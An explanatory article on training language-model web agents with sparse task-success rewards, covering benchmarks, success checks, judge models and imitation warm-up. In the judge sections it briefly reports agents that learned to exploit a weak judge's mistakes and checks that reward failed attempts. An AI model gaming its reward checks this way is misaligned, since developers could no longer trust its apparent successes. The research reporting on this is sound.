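# Training language-model web agents with sparse task-success rewards

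## What a web agent does and why its reward is sparse

A web agent is a language model that carries out a task in a web browser. Software gives the model the current page, the model outputs an action, such as a click or typed text, and the software performs that action in the browser. This repeats with each new page until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished or reaches the step limit.

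Developers commonly train web agents in two stages. The model first imitates recordings of successful attempts. It then makes its own attempts and receives a single reward at the end of each, usually 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Researchers call this reward sparse because the agent may visit twenty pages and receive only one number, which doesn't indicate how well it acted on any particular page.

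### One shopping task from start to finish

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on live websites and published two of its shopping runs. In one, the user asks the agent to find the cheapest black leather sofa with at least three seats and at least four stars, and add it to the cart.

The agent begins with the request and a start page. It finds the right product category, applies filters, opens a product, compares it with the requirements, selects the options the shop requires, and looks for the add-to-cart button. Across the two runs, the agent gave up on filters that had no effect and opened products directly, and it returned to the results page when a candidate missed a requirement. A request to order the sofa would add the checkout pages (address, payment, confirmation), but the loop would be the same.

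Systems differ in what the agent reads at each step. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of imitation websites on which much later work trains its agents, can present a page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a shortened outline that keeps only the relevant elements, each with a number, its role (such as a link), its text and its properties. If the outline contains the line "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent's whole action is "click [1582]". An agent that works from screenshots gives screen coordinates instead.

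A web agent chooses from a short list of actions. Yang and colleagues' agent has thirteen, covering the mouse, the keyboard, scrolling and navigation, browser tabs, and a final "done" that ends the attempt and delivers the answer to the user. One reply can chain several actions, so clicking the search box, typing "leather sofa" and pressing Enter can count as one step instead of three. The browser software also returns a short note on what each action did, for instance that the page did not move when the agent scrolled, or that the text in a field differs from what the agent typed.

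A single page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), so developers cannot keep every past page in the model's input. Later in a task, the agent therefore works from a condensed record of what it has seen. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each earlier page with a short placeholder and keeps the full list of actions. Yang and colleagues keep the model's earlier reasoning and the notes from the browser, but only the newest screenshot.

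### The same task in symbols

Papers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. It is a decision process because the agent chooses an action at each step and the choice affects what comes next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, written $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state. A shop's full state includes its database, its stock and the user's login session, but the agent gets a picture of only one page. Yang and colleagues point out that a screenshot after a click may not even show whether the click selected the intended element.

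| Symbol | Meaning | In the sofa task |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | the task | the request and the start page |
| $s_t$ | the full state at step $t$ | catalogue, cart, session, open tabs |
| $o_t$ | the observation | the page text or screenshot |
| $a_t$ | the action | a click on "Add to Cart" |
| $h_t$ | the history $(q, o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ | everything read and done so far |
| $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ | the policy | the probability of that click, given the history |
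| $\tau$ | the trajectory | the record of the whole attempt |
| $R(\tau)$ | the task-success reward | 1 if the right sofa is in the cart, otherwise 0 |

A step is one round of this loop: an observation goes in and an action comes out. Many papers call it a turn, and they call a trajectory a rollout or an episode. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives every possible action a probability; $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts. Because a language model writes its action one token at a time, the probability of an action is a product over its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_K$:

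$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_t, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, the average reward over the trajectories it produces. When each reward is 0 or 1, this average is the success rate on the training tasks.

Conventions vary slightly. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, score a failure as −1, treat the model's prompt as the full state, and include a discount factor $\gamma$ that can make later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues score an ordinary failure as 0 and reserve −1 for attempts that end in repeated malformed commands.

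### Why developers reward only the outcome

The first reason the reward is sparse is that checking only the outcome is cheap. If the task is to place an order, Zhou and colleagues' check verifies that the order exists. A short script can do this by reading the site's database or a page, and nobody has to grade the clicks. On a live website, the developer has no access to the database and usually asks another language model to judge the attempt from screenshots, which is still cheap. Yang and colleagues put a typical training run at 43,200 verdicts and about $545, a little over a cent per verdict.

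An outcome reward also lets the agent complete the task in any way that works. To buy a particular sofa, for example, it can search for the product name or browse the category and sort by price. Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence, but Zhou and colleagues objected that this ignores other valid ways to reach the goal. Rewarding individual steps has a similar problem, because someone has to decide beforehand which steps are good on a site where many different sequences work.

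The developer gives up information about which steps were right. Yang and colleagues describe an attempt to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The agent typed "dentist" into the search box of a health directory, correctly filtered for five-star ratings, and reported a name. But it never entered the zip code, and the directory had been searching around Quincy, Washington, the whole time. The judge model marked the attempt as a failure, and a verdict like that gives the correct use of the filter the same zero as the missing zip code. Just as easily, a successful attempt with three pointless detours gets a 1, and a simple training method then reinforces the detours along with the rest.

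Successes can also be very rare. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, define the sparse setting as one where the reward comes only at the end and only a small fraction of possible trajectories earn a high one. If a task needs ten correct steps and the agent gets each one right half the time, independently, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. At 90% per step, about one in three does. The odds are better on real websites, because an agent can often go back and correct a mistake, but a weak agent can still succeed so rarely that it practises for a long time and learns almost nothing.

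### Demonstrations and trial and error

Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by not using the reward. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way of training a language model on example answers, and its examples are demonstrations. For each recorded step, the model receives the history $h_t$, and training raises the probability of the action the demonstrator took. Every step has a target, and training doesn't require a browser. The demonstrations may come from people, hand-written scripts, or a stronger model. Vattikonda and colleagues, for example, use a 70-billion-parameter model to produce demonstrations for an 8-billion-parameter one.

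Imitation is limited because demonstrations cover only a small part of what can happen on a website. Liu and colleagues found that some agents trained first by imitation pressed "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every demonstration included that click while the boxes varied. Others repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box. Further training with reinforcement learning had not removed either error.

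In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts tasks, a success check scores the attempts, and training makes actions from the better attempts more probable and those from the worse attempts less probable. In GRPO, the method most web-agent work now uses, attempts are scored relative to others at the same task. The agent can find routes that no demonstrator took, and it gets practice in situations its own mistakes create. But it needs at least occasional success to learn from, and websites that allow a great many attempts. Yang and colleagues, for example, collected roughly 54,000 trajectories. Imitation learning usually comes first because it makes early successes frequent enough for reinforcement learning to work.

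### History

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), one of the first papers on web agents, introduced a platform on which agents did web tasks with raw keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on real sites, and the platform stored the web traffic so that researchers could replay an approximation of each site offline. The paper also introduced MiniWoB, a set of miniature web pages with simple tasks. The agents learned through both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. With behaviour cloning alone, on 17 hours of human data, they solved only 5% more tasks than random actions did.

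In 2018, Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to narrow the search. Their system derived a "workflow" from one example of forwarding an email: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, click "Send". The agent then tried random actions that fitted the workflow, which succeeded far more often than unrestricted clicking. A neural network learned from the successful attempts. On a checkbox task of up to 13 steps, the same network scored 0% after imitation plus ordinary reinforcement learning and 84% with workflows, from ten demonstrations.

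Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) returned to the plain recipe in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, concluding that earlier attempts had mainly lacked data. They collected 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks from 77 people, about 6,300 hours of work, and trained on imitation and reward at the same time. The agent matched the average human score across the tasks, and it did much worse when they removed either imitation or reward. They ran each condition only once, so the size of those gaps is uncertain. The agent was also not a language model in the current sense, because its text input had a vocabulary of only 370 words, with all other words assigned to shared slots.

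A large language model that can already read a page and follow an instruction can try a web task without special training, so much of the work of 2023 and 2024 relied on prompting. Early results were modest. Zhou and colleagues' best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of their tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24%. A version instructed to stop at impossible tasks did worse because it gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones.

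Researchers then returned to reinforcement learning, using it to train these models further. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes an early example, WebRL, which generates new practice tasks from the agent's previous attempts. WebRL depends on a separately trained judge model and on stored trajectories from older versions of the agent. In 2025 Wei and colleagues dropped both and trained the agent end to end, scoring the current model's attempts with fixed rules and updating the model directly from those scores. The success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their test tasks rose from 8.5% before any web training to 44.8%. By 2026 Yang and colleagues were using much the same method on live websites with a 4-billion-parameter model.

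In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer commercial models that operate a browser from screenshots, and developers also connect general-purpose models to a browser themselves. Microsoft's Fara-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoWeb are much smaller, and anyone can download their weights. The three commercial providers keep most of their training methods private, so the detailed public evidence on training with sparse rewards comes largely from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is hard to know how much of that evidence carries over to the large commercial agents.

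### The benchmarks

A few test sets recur throughout this research. Some use websites that researchers host themselves and can reset after each attempt. Others use live websites, which change without notice and sometimes block automated visitors.

- MiniWoB++ (self-hosted) is Liu and colleagues' extension of MiniWoB, with tasks that range from clicking a button to booking a flight on a toy form. Vattikonda and colleagues use 30 of its tasks, which a good agent finishes in two to five steps.
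- WorkArena consists of 33 office tasks, typically three to ten steps long. It runs on test copies of ServiceNow, a commercial business-software platform, and not on the public web.
- WebArena (self-hosted) has 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, with a map and an encyclopaedia alongside.
- WebArena-Lite (self-hosted) uses the same sites. It sets aside 165 tasks that people have verified for testing and leaves the other 647 for training.
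- WebVoyager (live) has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites. Many are easy: Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, solved 51% of a sample with an agent that only ran a Google search and opened one of the results.
- Online-Mind2Web (live) is Xue and colleagues' harder alternative, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. The same search agent solved 22% of a sample. The authors left out sites with strong protection against bots, so the open web is somewhat less welcoming than this benchmark.
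- DeepShop (live) has 150 shopping tasks, each with several requirements at once, much like the sofa.

Tasks on live sites also go out of date. Of the 650 tasks that Xue and colleagues drew from Mind2Web, a collection released in 2023, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution.

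## Choosing the websites, the tasks and the success check

Before training starts, the developer decides which websites the agent will practise on, which tasks it will attempt there, and how to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The choice of website largely determines the success check, because a script can inspect a site's database only if the developer runs the site.

### Self-hosted, live and predicted websites

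On a self-hosted site such as WebArena's shop, the agent can place orders and delete posts without affecting anyone, and the developer can restore the site afterwards. Resetting matters for reinforcement learning because training compares several attempts at the same task, and the comparison is fair only if they all start from the same state.

Resets take time, though, and skipping them causes errors. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a general computer-use agent, warns that changes left by earlier WebArena runs can affect the outcome of later tasks. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), a study of judge models, a pass through 910 tasks took 2 days and 20 hours without resets and 3 days and 18 hours with them. Some of the sites also work poorly when many agents use them at once. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) left out WebArena's code-hosting and store-management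 sites because neither supported the parallel data collection its training needed.

The bigger drawback of self-hosted sites is that there are few of them. WebArena-Lite's training tasks cover only half a dozen, and an agent that has learned where the filters are on one shopping site may be no better at using another.

Live websites offer far more variety, including the pop-ups, redirects and odd layouts that the agent will meet in use. But the same clicks can lead to different pages on different days, and researchers can't reset a live site such as Amazon. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists unintended purchases, account changes and form submissions among the irreversible actions an agent might take during training. Training also puts load on other people's sites.

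Ding and colleagues avoid live sites during training by having another language model predict the pages. They fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on recorded browsing. The model receives a page's accessibility tree and an action, describes what the action changes, and applies that description to the old page to produce the new one. The agent then acts on the predicted page, and the process repeats for up to five steps. Each attempt starts from a page somewhere in a recorded trajectory, so five steps can cover the end of a long task as well as the beginning. A model also provides the reward by judging whether the imagined attempt succeeded.

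The 8-billion-parameter agent solved 15.8% of WebArena tasks after imitation alone and 31.0% after additional training with the fine-tuned simulator. It reached only 20.9% when the simulator was the same 120-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

The main limit is that prediction errors accumulate. When an action changed only part of a page, the predicted change matched the recorded one 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a substantially different page, and roughly 12% of those predictions were completely wrong, which implies a completely wrong page on about 4% of steps. If the errors are independent, about 20% of five-step attempts and nearly half of fifteen-step attempts contain at least one such page. This fits the finding that agents learned best from imagined attempts of four to five steps.

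Agents that trained only on imagined attempts did worse than the agent that had only imitated demonstrations. In the main experiment, half the training trajectories were recordings from real websites. The method therefore reduces the number of new visits to real websites, but it still needs many recordings of earlier visits.

### Where the tasks come from

A live website comes without tasks, so Zhou, Yang and colleagues used a language model to write them. This task proposer receives only the site's name if the site is well known, but it can also receive screenshots taken while people used the site if it is obscure or self-hosted. The agent attempts the proposed tasks, a judge model scores the attempts, and the agent learns to imitate the successful ones.

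On 13 live WebVoyager sites, this raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 14.9% after ordinary imitation to 22.3%. On 85 sites the agent had never visited, the rate rose from 9.1% to 16.3%. Claude 3 Sonnet judged both the training attempts and the WebVoyager results, so the agent could have learned to pass its checks without getting better at the tasks. Two other results make it less likely that this explains the whole gain. On self-hosted tasks with rule-based checks, success rose from 18.0% to 24.6%. People also reviewed 200 attempts from each agent and disagreed with the judge on 8.6% of them.

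The model that proposes and judges tasks does not have to be good at doing them. Checking that a sofa is in a cart, for example, is much easier than putting it there. Qwen2-VL-7B completed 1.4% of the WebVoyager tasks itself, but an agent trained on that model's proposed tasks and judgments reached 21.7%.

A model that proposes tasks from a site's name can easily propose ones the site doesn't support. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of PAE in *WebGym* and start from existing tasks instead, combining ten public collections and expanding them into 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a rubric listing the facts that must hold for an attempt to count as a success. The number of facts measures the task's difficulty.

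The rubrics are also used to make easier versions of hard tasks. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert in the United States or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition, with details of the pianist and the concert. Its rubric has two facts about which concerts qualify, three about the pianist and four about the concert, so its difficulty is nine. The procedure turns this task into five smaller ones, such as finding only the pianist's details. If the full task is possible, the smaller ones should be too, and a weak agent is more likely to succeed at them occasionally.

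Bai and colleagues tested their agent on 1,167 tasks, each from a different website that did not appear in training. Its success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-4o scored 27.1% with the same prompt and no training, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks.

They also varied the mix of tasks. Removing half of the subject areas lowered the best score from 34.5% to 31.0%. The remaining tasks still far outnumbered the attempts in a training run, so variety seems to help for reasons beyond avoiding repetition. Training only on easy tasks gave 36.9%, and sampling uniformly from the whole collection, which is about 80% easy tasks, gave 38.2%. That difference is about the size of the test's sampling error, so it isn't strong evidence that the harder tasks helped. A shorter step limit accounted for the rest of the improvement. Each of these scores is the highest point on a test curve, so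 it somewhat overstates performance.

Yang and colleagues took WebGym's 292,000 tasks and kept about 2,200 for reinforcement learning. They removed:

- tasks that overlapped with their test benchmarks (WebGym had absorbed both Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop);
- the smaller tasks that WebGym had split off from larger ones;
- tasks on obscure or unstable websites;
- near-duplicates.

To find near-duplicates, they converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places requests with similar meanings close together. They then dropped any request too similar to one they had already kept. A similarity threshold of 0.99 left 15,601 tasks, which they used as candidates for demonstrations. A stricter threshold of 0.95 left the 2,200 tasks.

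It is surprising that so few tasks were enough, given how much variety helped Bai and colleagues. The two groups used different algorithms, models and tests, so their results don't settle how many tasks a developer needs. But the number of tasks in WebGym overstates its variety, because tasks that PAE generated for 13 websites make up a large part of the collection, and the 20 most common websites account for about half of it.

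### Rule-based checks

WebArena checks success by comparing the agent's final answer with a reference text, checking the address of the final page, or running a short program that inspects the site. One task asks the agent to post a question on the discussion site about whether the user needs a car in New York. A program then finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", the path of the New York forum, and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

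This check gives the same result every time, but the result can be wrong. It fails a post that asks "Do I need a car in New York City?", which does what the user wanted, and passes one that reads "Nobody needs a car in NYC", which isn't a question.

Many of WebArena's errors have this form. *Surfer 2* counts 176 tasks that accept any answer containing certain text and 45 that require an exact match. If the correct number is 5 and the rule only checks for that character, then "15" passes. A strict rule can instead reject a correct answer. *AgentOccam* (2024), which introduced a simple prompted web agent, lists tasks where the rule rejected an answer because it was more complete than the reference. It also describes ambiguous instructions, such as a request to "draft" an email through the shop's contact form. An agent could reasonably send the message or leave it in the form, but a rule that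 expects one will fail the other.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed a sample of failure verdicts from five benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was broken. The agent had succeeded in 5 of the 23 WebArena attempts reviewed. The WebArena sample is small, and because the audit covered only failure verdicts, it doesn't measure how often the rules pass a failed attempt. *Let's Think in Two Steps* did repair some rules that had passed failed attempts, as well as some tasks where nothing on the site matched the user's request.

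*WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of more tedious web tasks, examined the WebArena tasks that three strong agents had all failed, which were 229 of the 684 tasks outside the map site. About 134 of these were faulty, 75 in the task description or reference answer and 59 in the success check. That is roughly a fifth of the 684, so a perfect agent might score only about 80% under the original rules.

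Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in a benchmark's average score, but in training they cause different problems. A task whose check always fails gives the agent nothing to learn from. A check that sometimes fails good attempts makes correct actions less probable. A check that passes bad attempts is probably worse, because training makes the wrongly rewarded behavior more common, which then earns the agent more undeserved reward.

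The most thorough repair is *WebArena Verified*, which audited all 812 tasks. It replaces substring matching with comparisons based on the type of answer, which accept different ways of writing the same value but not different numbers. For tasks that change something on the site, it checks the site's stored data. Agents must also return their answers in a fixed format with a status code. The public release, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, keeps the original websites and can score an attempt later from its recorded network traffic.

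Human review can introduce new errors if reviewers are generous. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) changes a failure to a success only when the evidence shows that the agent met the task's requirements and that the rule was at fault. Reviewers look first at the state of the website and the task's records, then at screenshots and the results of actions, and last at the agent's answer and notes. They don't count intentions the agent never carried out or claims supported only by the agent's own memory.

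### How a judge model scores an attempt

On live websites, a judge model usually replaces the rules. Yang and colleagues still use simple rules to catch the clear failures, which saves calls to the judge. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The software checks the format of the agent's replies. If repeated malformed commands ended the attempt, the reward is −1.
2. The software checks how the attempt ended. If the agent ran out of steps or never gave a final answer, the attempt gets 0 without a verdict from the judge.
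3. Otherwise, the judge receives the task, the final answer, three recent screenshots, and a list of the agent's actions with the browser's notes on each.
4. The judge explains its reasoning and then writes "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". Its instructions are to trust the screenshots where they conflict with the action list or the answer, and to fail an attempt that completes only part of the task.
5. A short program turns the verdict into 1 or 0. It searches for "NOT SUCCESS" first, because that phrase also contains the word "SUCCESS". An unreadable verdict counts as 0.

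If $F(\tau)$ is 1 when the trajectory follows the required format and 0 when it doesn't, and $J(\tau)$ is the score from steps 2 to 5, the reward is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if repeated format errors ended the attempt,} \\ 0 & \text{if } F(\tau) = 0, \\ J(\tau) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The −1 penalty makes a broken command score lower than failing the task with valid commands, so training encourages the agent to keep producing commands that the browser can carry out.

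Judging the final outcome seems to work better than two alternatives that Zhou, Yang and colleagues tried. First, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, and trained on the steps it approved. This made the agent worse than it was before training, because the judge was too generous. They also asked the model to write a checking program for each task, in the style of WebArena. These programs often used made-up success criteria, such as reaching an address that did not exist, so most tasks became impossible to learn.

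A judge model's verdicts also depend on the evidence it receives. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that its two judge models changed 12 and 13 verdicts when screenshots were removed from the evidence. The number of attempts they caught that had been wrongly marked as failures fell from 14 to 8 for the first judge and from 10 to 6 for the second.

Three recent screenshots may not show something that happened earlier, such as the price of the first of two products. Bai and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o pick out the important screenshots from the whole attempt and check each rubric item against them. The agent gets the reward only if every item is satisfied. If the original task came with a reference answer, that answer overrides GPT-4o's judgment.

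Bai and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 80 attempts. The rubric improved accuracy and precision (the share of attempts marked successful that really were) for all three judge models they tried. With GPT-4o it also lowered recall (the share of real successes that the judge recognised), because some rubrics were too strict. They accept the lower recall because missing some successes slows learning, whereas rewarding failures teaches the agent the wrong behaviour. That seems right for training, but a developer who measured an agent with the same strict judge would underestimate its success rate.

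### What a judge costs and how often it is right

Using GPT-4.1 as the judge costs about $545 per training run, which becomes expensive over many experiments, so Yang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge. They collected 12,500 varied attempts, had GPT-4.1 judge them, and trained the small model to reproduce its explanations and verdicts.

The small judge's verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 89.8% of 500 further attempts. Agents trained with the small judge averaged 68.3% across three live benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for agents trained with GPT-4.1. Other models scored those benchmarks, so the results don't depend on the small judge's own verdicts. A general-purpose model of the same size was a much worse judge, and the agent trained with it learned to exploit its mistakes.

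Agreement with GPT-4.1 is still a poor measure of how often the small judge is right. If GPT-4.1 wrongly accepts sofas with two seats, a model that learns from its verdicts will probably accept them too, and the comparison counts this shared mistake as agreement. Suppose GPT-4.1 were right 85% of the time. A judge that agreed with it on 90% of attempts could then be right anywhere from 75% to 95% of the time, depending on which of the two was wrong when they disagreed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on judge models for contracts and code, describes the same weakness in one of its own benchmarks. People had scored only 15 of the 54 code directories and a model had labelled the rest, so most of the measured agreement was with that model.

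AgentRewardBench offers a more direct test. It contains 1,302 web-agent attempts from five benchmarks, each with an expert's verdict on whether the agent succeeded. Yang and colleagues report these overall results:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' 8B judge | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| WebJudge-7B, an earlier judge trained for web tasks | 75.7% | 58.0% |

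If training used the judge's verdicts, 27 of every 100 rewarded attempts would really be failures, because the judge's precision is 73%. Its recall figure means that about 27 of every 100 real successes would also earn no reward.

Yang and colleagues regard their judge's result as a lower bound. The attempts in AgentRewardBench came from other agents with different actions, and they lack most of the browser notes that the judge normally reads. The judge plausibly does better on the attempts it was built for, but measuring the difference would require human labels on those attempts.

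Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of real successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, the judge rewards 35 successes and 5 failures, so its precision is about 88%. If the agent succeeds in only 10, the judge rewards 7 successes and 9 failures, and its precision falls to 44%. Its rewards are therefore least reliable at the start of training or on the hardest tasks, where successes are rare. This is another reason to train the agent by imitation first.

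### Separating the agent's failures from the website's

On a live site, an attempt can fail because the agent chose badly or because the page never loaded. If both failures get a reward of 0, training makes the agent's actions less likely even when they were sensible.

Yang and colleagues reduce this problem in several ways. Each attempt runs in its own isolated browser environment, so a crash or leftover cookie from one attempt can't affect another. The software retries the first page load several times, because many network errors are temporary. It also records why each attempt ended, with separate labels for finishing the task, running out of steps, malformed commands, browser errors and failures to start. When the infrastructure breaks or the judge times out, the developers can give the attempt zero weight in the update, so the model learns nothing from it. A reward of 0 would still affect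 the update, because it counts as a worse result than another attempt's 1.

Sites that repeatedly fail to load can go on a blacklist, and Bai and colleagues keep a similar list of sites that refuse access. Excluding these sites avoids wasted attempts but biases the training set towards sites that allow automated access.

Some failures remain hard to classify automatically. If a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) appears halfway through a task, the page has loaded correctly and the browser reports no error. The agent may try a few things and run out of steps, leaving a log that looks much like an ordinary failure. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed attempts from test runs without a paid service for getting past such blocks. They attributed 51 to access problems and other trouble with the site or browser, 27 to poor reasoning or missing knowledge, and 13 to misreading or misclicking the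 page. The other 9 came from unclear tasks and, in a few cases, from a judge that had marked a correct attempt as a failure.

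## Warming up the model by imitating demonstrations

Developers usually start with behaviour cloning, because an untrained model may succeed too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. The model gains less from reinforcement learning if it has had too little cloning and keeps failing, or so much that it has settled into one fixed way of doing each task.

### The behaviour-cloning loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Wei and colleagues write it as

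$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h_t, a_t) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrated steps. A ten-step demonstration adds ten entries, each pairing a history $h_t$ with the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to that action.
- The logarithm and the minus sign turn the probability into a penalty. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6, so the largest penalties come from steps where the model would almost certainly have done something else.
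- $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all the demonstrated steps.

The action is a string of tokens inside a much longer text that also holds the request and the page. If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of that whole text, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_n m_n \log \pi_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}),$$

where the mask $m_n$ is 1 for the tokens of the demonstrated action and 0 for everything else. *PACT* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, has the same restriction in its imitation loss.

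The mask excludes the page's tokens from the loss because the browser supplies them and the agent never has to write them. Without the mask, most of the training would go into predicting web pages. If a page has 3,000 tokens and the action has 30, the action would account for only about 1% of the terms in the sum. The model still reads the masked tokens, and training still changes how it uses them to choose an action.

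An "action" here is everything the agent writes in its reply. In Yang and colleagues' demonstrations, this includes the reasoning before the browser command, so the model learns to imitate the demonstrator's reasoning as well as its commands.

Because every history in $\mathcal{D}$ comes from the demonstrator, the loss doesn't prepare the agent for situations that its own mistakes create. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) traces the standard remedy to a 2011 method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert then says what to do in the situations it reached. DAgger needs an expert throughout training, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a success check.

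*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) shows that imitation can carry over poorly to longer tasks. It uses artificial screens connected by clickable icons, and its demonstrations covered every single-click connection. After imitation, the agent completed 99.7% of one-click routes, 19.6% of three-click routes and 0.3% of seven-click routes. Reinforcement learning on whole attempts raised the seven-click figure only to 2.9%.

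### Where demonstrations come from

*WebChain* (2026) is a large collection of recordings of people using real websites, intended partly as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Recordings can be useful even if they don't show completed tasks. *Building Autonomous GUI Navigation via Agentic-Q Estimation and Step-Wise Policy Optimization* (2026) first trains the model on recordings of expert browsing that nobody checked for task completion. This teaches the model to read pages and produce valid clicks and scrolls, and later training teaches it to finish tasks.

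On a self-hosted site, developers can write scripts instead. For WebArena-Lite, researchers listed what each site can do, then wrote task templates and a program to solve each one using Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from code. Running these programs produced 1,186 training samples containing 9,460 trajectories, which Wei and colleagues used for their warm-up. The scripts are reliable but cover only tasks that fit a template.

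The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes another option, a system called Explorer in which some models wander through a site and others then write, for each path, an instruction that it would have fulfilled.

Most common for live websites is to copy a stronger model and keep only its successes. Yang and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They took the 15,601 candidate tasks left after filtering WebGym.
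2. A 235-billion-parameter open model attempted each task four times, which makes about 62,000 attempts.
3. GPT-4.1 judged whether each attempt succeeded.
4. From the successes, they used the part of the collection that densely covers popular websites, and kept the shortest successful attempt at each task.
5. They capped the number of tasks per website, which left 412 demonstrations from 70 sites.

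The researchers deliberately kept few demonstrations so that the small model would become competent enough to explore without imitating the larger model too closely. Imitation raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate across three live benchmarks from 39.3% to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning later raised it to 68.4%, above the larger model's 62.3%.

Keeping the shortest success removes pointless detours, but it probably removes useful examples of the agent noticing and correcting a mistake too. It may also favour attempts that skipped a requirement but still passed the judge. *Speculative Rollback Correction* instead requires every demonstration to pass a strict check, then sorts the successes by how the agent worked (by searching, by browsing, or with many corrections) so that the training set can include each kind.

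Some evidence from mathematics suggests that favouring short examples can be harmful. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that imitating only the shortest solutions in a dataset often gave better scores at first, but worse scores after reinforcement learning, than imitating solutions of varied length. However, their rule tends to select easy problems, whereas Yang and colleagues choose the shortest solution to each task, so hard tasks can stay in the set.

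### Why reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures

GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so the model learns nothing about the task if every attempt in the group fails or every attempt succeeds.

Suppose the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts. All succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

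$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

For groups of five, the size Yang and colleagues use:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 6% | 27% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 32% | 85% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 23% |

Raising the success rate from 6% to 20% therefore makes useful groups two and a half times as common. Yang and colleagues discard groups with identical rewards and keep sampling until they have 48 usable groups. If every task had a 6% success rate, that would take about 900 attempts per round of training, compared with about 360 at 20%.

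The 27% in the table is an upper limit, because real tasks differ in difficulty and this makes mixed groups less common. An agent with an average success rate of 6% might always solve 6% of its tasks and never solve the others, in which case it would produce no mixed groups. More generally, the formula's graph bends downwards, so for any given average success rate, mixed groups are most common when all tasks are equally hard.

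### Training with and without a warm-up

Wei and colleagues tested three starting points for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on WebArena-Lite:

| Warm-up | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | slightly lower |
| Standard demonstrations | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Demonstrations with long reasoning | 24.5% | 30.3% |

Without a warm-up, the model often produced incomplete commands, such as a click with no target, and rarely earned a reward. Wei and colleagues hypothesise that it knew too little about web tasks to explore usefully. The table of mixed groups fits this explanation, because at most about a quarter of groups of five would have been informative at the start.

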